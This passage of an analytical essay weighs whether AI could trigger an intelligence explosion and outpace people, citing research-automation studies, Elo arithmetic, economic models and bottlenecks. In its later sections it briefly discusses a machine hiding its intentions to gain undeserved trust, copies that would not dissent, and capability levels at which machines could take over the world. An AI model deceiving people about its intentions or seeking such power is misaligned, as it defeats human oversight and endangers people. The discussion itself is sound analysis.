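Researchers can also learn from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full scale were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, one such improvement would not make an explosion possible, because the limit would return once there were enough researchers. For that, AI systems would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. Chan and colleagues note that some such predictions already work from very small scales, but that the tests may provide little information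 about what works in the largest models.

Even with enough computers, each round of improvement takes time. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If a round never took less than three months and each one made the system 50% better, growth would settle at about fivefold a year, however able the system became. Ord proves that if rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, ability can't reach infinity in finite time, no matter how much each round adds. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while machines took over the research, continue for a while at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off.

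### How well AI does AI research

The most direct evidence comes from asking AI systems to do the research. Chan and colleagues cite a case where AI systems found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research. In another case, an automated system came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, though only for a workshop, where standards can be lower than at a main conference.

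*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by a team based at Princeton University, describes a test in which AI agents did badly. The team gave the agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor data. They also finished early, with more than half of the budget for running the models unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

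AI systems are much more useful as assistants. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they handed over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026).

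Infobae also reports that researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some said they developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one said that the agent had identified key insights. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited every idea to people.

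Overall progress at Anthropic has sped up. After an 11-week investigation, METR reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure very uncertain, Infobae reports. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing the evidence could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

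Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these guesses as very weak evidence, but they could be right even though the company's progress only doubled. If AI did 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, all the work together would take about half the time.

The doubling shows that AI can speed up AI research, but not that *φ* is above 1. Better tools could raise *k* once, and the company would then progress at a faster but steady rate. To tell a one-time rise in *k* from a *φ* above 1, we would need to see whether progress kept accelerating without more people or computers. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

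### Why no animal has redesigned its own brain

Evolution can't provide the missing evidence. A clever crow may find more food and raise more young, but what it learns doesn't change the genes it passes on. Its cleverness also doesn't make helpful mutations more common or combine them into a better design. So in terms of the equation, the rate at which selection improves a brain depends very little on how good the brain already is.

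Our ancestors came closer to using their intelligence to produce more of it. Tools and cooking provided energy that could feed a larger brain, and shared knowledge made a larger brain more useful. But these changes only altered what selection favoured. Improvements to the brain still depended on chance mutations, which can take tens of thousands of years to spread, whereas a software company can test a change in an afternoon.

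The absence of superintelligent animals is only weak evidence against Good's intelligence explosion. No animal ever tried to design a better brain, so this absence can't show that such attempts fail. It is still evidence against the idea that every small increase in intelligence brings large benefits and takes few resources.

Advocates of an explosion can't draw much support from evolution either. An AI's ability to improve its own hardware and algorithms, which Yudkowsky emphasises, should make growth faster. But how much faster depends on *φ*, which we can't infer from fossils or living animals.

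## Would a smarter agent outpace everything else?

If a machine becomes far more capable than people, whether it improves itself or its developers improve it, its ability will make it more powerful only where better thinking leads to better results and nothing else it needs is in shorter supply.

### How much room is there to do better?

A machine can greatly outperform people at a task only if human performance leaves a lot of room for improvement, and Grace points out that some tasks leave none. Two careful players always draw at tic-tac-toe, so even the most intelligent player can't beat a careful opponent. Other tasks leave little room because people already get most of the value. Designers still improve the fork, but if today's forks are 95% as good as a fork can be, even a perfect designer can add only about 5%.

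Complicated tasks can leave little room for improvement too. Small errors in a weather forecast grow until the forecast is useless. If they double every two days, halving the errors in today's measurements extends the useful forecast by only two days, and halving them again adds two more. Cleverer forecasters using the same instruments would gain even less.

Grace expects much more headroom where people use clumsy methods. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so it was predictable that calculators would beat them at arithmetic. She also expects headroom where thinking takes up most of the time on a job and finishing twice as fast is worth twice as much. She guesses that the tasks that matter have a lot of headroom, though she says this isn't obvious.

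Success in a contest depends on being better than the rival. If one company's adverts become more persuasive, it takes customers from a competitor until the competitor's adverts improve too. Each company can always gain by getting ahead, but if both improve equally, neither has more customers than before. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers, while everything else stays the same.

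### An expensive lead can still win

An agent can win contests reliably even if each gain in skill takes more resources than the last. A lead of 400 Elo points gives odds of ten to one, regardless of the resources used to gain it. At 60 points per doubling of computing power, such a lead takes about 100 times the rival's computing power. This is an inefficient use of hardware, but the rival would need a hundredfold increase of its own to catch up.

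Extending the lead adds less and less to the chance of winning a game. Ignoring draws, the first 400 points raise it from 50% to 91%. The next 400 raise it only to 99% and take another hundredfold increase in computing power. That second increase would be a waste of money in a friendly tournament, but it might be worth almost any price to an army that could not survive a single defeat, because it would cut the risk of losing from 1 in 11 to 1 in 101.

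### Gaps that the weaker player cannot see

People may underestimate headroom because they cannot tell apart two opponents who are both far better than they are. Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* is about this. Its main character, Mr Humman, is a small-town chess player who believes he has reached the top tier, where nobody is really better than anyone else. He gives himself a 40% chance against Mr Assi, a visiting International Master. Players with that title are rated at least 2,400, so Humman would need a rating of about 2,330 for that chance.

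Humman's rating is far below that, and he loses. Assi ignores most of his mistakes so that the game lasts long enough for him to learn something. Humman thinks the game was close until he lost his last rook, and attributes the result to luck. The only advantage he sees in Assi is speed, because Assi moves immediately and plays several people at the same time.

The Elo formula shows why Humman can learn so little from his own games about how two much stronger players compare. If he were rated 1,400, he would beat a player rated 2,400 about once in 317 games, and a player rated 2,800 about once in 3,160. He would probably lose all 20 games of a match against either of them, even though the 2,800 player would be a ten-to-one favorite against the 2,400 player.

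Humman also believes that a species with language and abstract thought has reached the highest possible level of intelligence. The story is a good answer to anyone who believes this because they can't imagine what a better mind would do differently, but it doesn't show that such a mind would have as large an advantage outside chess. Even Assi says that chess is a small world in which one player can simply be better than another, and that Humman must know many things about the wider world that Assi doesn't.

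### How far does the world resemble chess?

Luck plays a larger part in most of life than in chess, where players start with equal forces, see the whole board and roll no dice. If chance settled half of all lawsuits and the better lawyer won the rest, a perfect lawyer would win only 75% of cases. But luck evens out over a long series, and the same lawyer would have a 99% chance of winning more than half of 21 cases. Intelligence should therefore matter less in a single election or battle than in share trading, where one firm can make thousands of small bets.

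Agents also start from unequal positions. A grandmaster who begins without a queen can still beat a beginner, but will usually lose to another grandmaster. A very intelligent machine with no money, land or allies would start with a handicap too, and nobody knows how large a handicap its intelligence could overcome.

Outside chess, people can gain by working with someone who is better than they are at everything. Humman offers to play as Assi's partner and cites the economic theory of comparative advantage. Tessa, a young woman who argues with him, explains the theory. One country needs an hour to make a sausage and two hours to make a bun. Another, which has machines, needs two minutes for a sausage and one for a bun. If the first country trades a sausage for a bun, it saves an hour and the second saves a minute. But the second country no longer gains if shipping the bun or checking the sausage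 takes it more than a minute. Assi would likewise need longer to explain a chess problem to Humman than to solve it himself. By the same reasoning, people would keep a role beside much smarter machines only where their help was worth more than the effort of dealing with them.

Grace thinks people have better prospects because they will have AI tools of their own. An AI agent that made pictures would have worked much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with the image generators of late 2022. She expects the agent's advantage over a person with tools to be smallest for large, one-off tasks. Someone who is quick at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries, but anyone can fetch a calculator before making a big financial decision. Tools help people keep up only as long as the person still adds something. If the gap were as wide as the one between Humman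 and Assi, the person would only slow the tool down.

### Money, allies, trust and rights

Intelligence is only one source of power. Grace lists others, including money, social standing, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy. People who expect the smartest agent to win in the end assume that intelligence outweighs all of these, and she knows of no reason to think so.

One way to test the assumption is to calculate how long a smarter agent would take to catch up with those who start with more. Suppose a machine owns 1% of the world's wealth, and people own the rest and increase it by 5% a year. If the machine's wealth grows by 10% a year, it will match theirs after about 99 years. If its wealth doubles every year, it will take about seven. Both figures assume that people let the machine keep and reinvest what it earns, which they could refuse to do.

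People may also avoid a machine they don't trust, even if it does better work. A machine that earns its owner $1,000 a day but has a 1% chance each day of causing $200,000 of damage loses $1,000 a day on average. A less able but reliable employee would be a better choice. This caution protects people only if they can tell which machines are unreliable. A machine that was good at hiding its intentions could win more trust than it deserved.

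Grace compares AI systems to large companies, which also pursue goals, seek power and do things far beyond what any individual can do. Companies cause problems, but people have so far kept those problems under control. One reason may be that a company consists of people, who can refuse an order, resign or go to the police. Copies of a single machine might not dissent in these ways.

### When thinking is not the bottleneck

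In many fields, thinking is not the slowest part of the work. Amodei goes through several of these fields and asks how much being smarter would help, and how soon. He imagines AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most subjects and guesses what they could achieve in five to ten years.

| Field | What limits progress besides intelligence | Amodei's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | Slow experiments, poor data, the complexity of living things, clinical trials | 50 to 100 years of normal progress |
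| Mental health | Much the same | Cures for most mental illness |
| Poor countries' economies | Corruption, weak institutions, public suspicion | Growth of 20% a year as a "dream scenario" |
| Peace and democracy | Opponents who also have AI | No built-in tendency towards either |

Amodei is most optimistic about biology because he thinks that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of its progress. An example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method derived from the immune system of bacteria. He believes that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. The discoveries could also have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial system for about 25 years before anyone saw that it could edit genes.

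The second argument relies on hindsight. Biologists knew of many other oddities in bacteria, and nobody could tell in advance which would become useful. Repeated success may also come partly from the money and staff that an early discovery attracts. A tenfold speed-up is plausible, but these examples support it only weakly. Amodei himself doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and often build on each other.

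Experiments on cells can take days or weeks, those on animals often take months, and those on people often take years. A smarter system might find a drug sooner, but it could not make patients' bodies respond to the drug faster. This delay is the biggest problem for drugs against ageing, because ageing happens over decades.

But progress can be fast even with long delays. With enough patients and money, companies could test 100 drugs at once and have them all ready after the same few years. Better drugs also need smaller trials. If a drug's effect is three times as large, researchers need only about a ninth as many patients to detect it. Amodei notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months. Thinking can sometimes replace an experiment. Tessa points out that biologists once had to make a protein and study it with X-rays to learn its shape, which the AI program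 AlphaFold can now predict.

Whether thinking can replace physical work is also the main question in an economic model by Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. They divide the economy into a physical part, which moves and makes things, and an intelligence part, which decides how:

*Y* = [*τP*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *τ*)*I*<sup>*ρ*</sup>]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

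*Y* is the economy's output, *P* is physical production, *I* is intelligence, and *τ* is the weight of the physical part. The exponent *ρ* describes how easily one part can replace the other. If *ρ* is negative, output requires both parts. If *ρ* is between 0 and 1, more of one can make up for a lack of the other. The table shows what happens if *P* stays at 1 and both parts have equal weight.

| Intelligence | Output if *ρ* is −1 | Output if *ρ* is 0.5 |
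|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

In the middle column, unlimited intelligence only doubles output. Kording and Marinescu call this *intelligence saturation* and think it is the likelier case. But they take their value of *ρ* from research on how easily manufacturers can replace workers with machines, and that value may not apply to AI. They also point to the small effects of early chatbots, which saved Danish office workers about 3% of their time, though this is weak evidence about later systems that can do a day's work alone. The limit in the table depends on *P* staying the same. If intelligent systems could design and run robots that build more robots, *P* would grow, and so would output.

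Institutions are another bottleneck, because they take time to change how they work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that AI's effects will unfold over decades. According to Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars review each other's work, the two separate the invention of a technology from its innovation and diffusion. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built with it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. One of Narayanan's examples is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor.

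*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a slow start would not make AI similar to earlier technologies. Slow diffusion also protects less against a single leader than against sudden change across society. If most companies take 20 years to reorganise around AI and one takes two, that company leads because the others are slow. A new company that relied on AI from the start would not need to reorganise at all.

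### Many copies, running fast

A group of machines could outpace people even if no single machine were brilliant, because developers can copy machines and run them fast. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei uses the same description for the level of AI he considers a danger to civilisation. Grace also thinks total capability matters. She says machines with slightly more combined capability than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but machines as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could.

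Faster thinking helps less if the work includes a lot of waiting. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, progress might be only 50 times as fast. If research consisted only of thinking and waiting, that would mean researchers now spend about 2% of their time waiting, which seems low for people who depend on long computer experiments. If they spent half their time waiting, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace. A 50-fold speedup makes more sense if researchers switch to smaller experiments that finish sooner, as Yudkowsky expects.

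Running many copies helps most when the copies try different things. If one attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance and 500 have a 99% chance. But copies of the same system tend to fail at the same problems. METR found that GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near the limit of its ability, so more attempts at those would probably not have helped.

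People can think independently but are bad at combining their thoughts. In 1999, Kasparov beat an internet team of more than 50,000 people at chess, even though the team had a day for each move, chess programs to check its ideas and advice from Russian grandmasters. Yudkowsky concludes that beating a thousand brains working side by side takes less than a thousand times the processing power of one brain.

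The game is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the voters were amateurs and Kasparov sometimes consulted two experts of his own. He also said he had never put so much effort into a game. Better organisation seems to have made the team much stronger. Three years earlier, another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd that chose its moves by majority vote. In the 1999 game, Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, kept a record of possible moves and the best replies, which other players corrected and extended. The team followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Copies of a machine could keep such a record much more easily than thousands of strangers on an internet forum.

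Good organisation would not remove weaknesses that all the copies share. If a model tended to overrate its own ideas, every copy would too, and a vote among a million of them would not correct the error.

Copies therefore help most where something else can judge their work. In mathematics, a proof checker can find the one correct proof among a million attempts. Nobody has a similar program for picking out the best research report, so a million copies should help much more with proving theorems than with deciding what to study or what the results mean.
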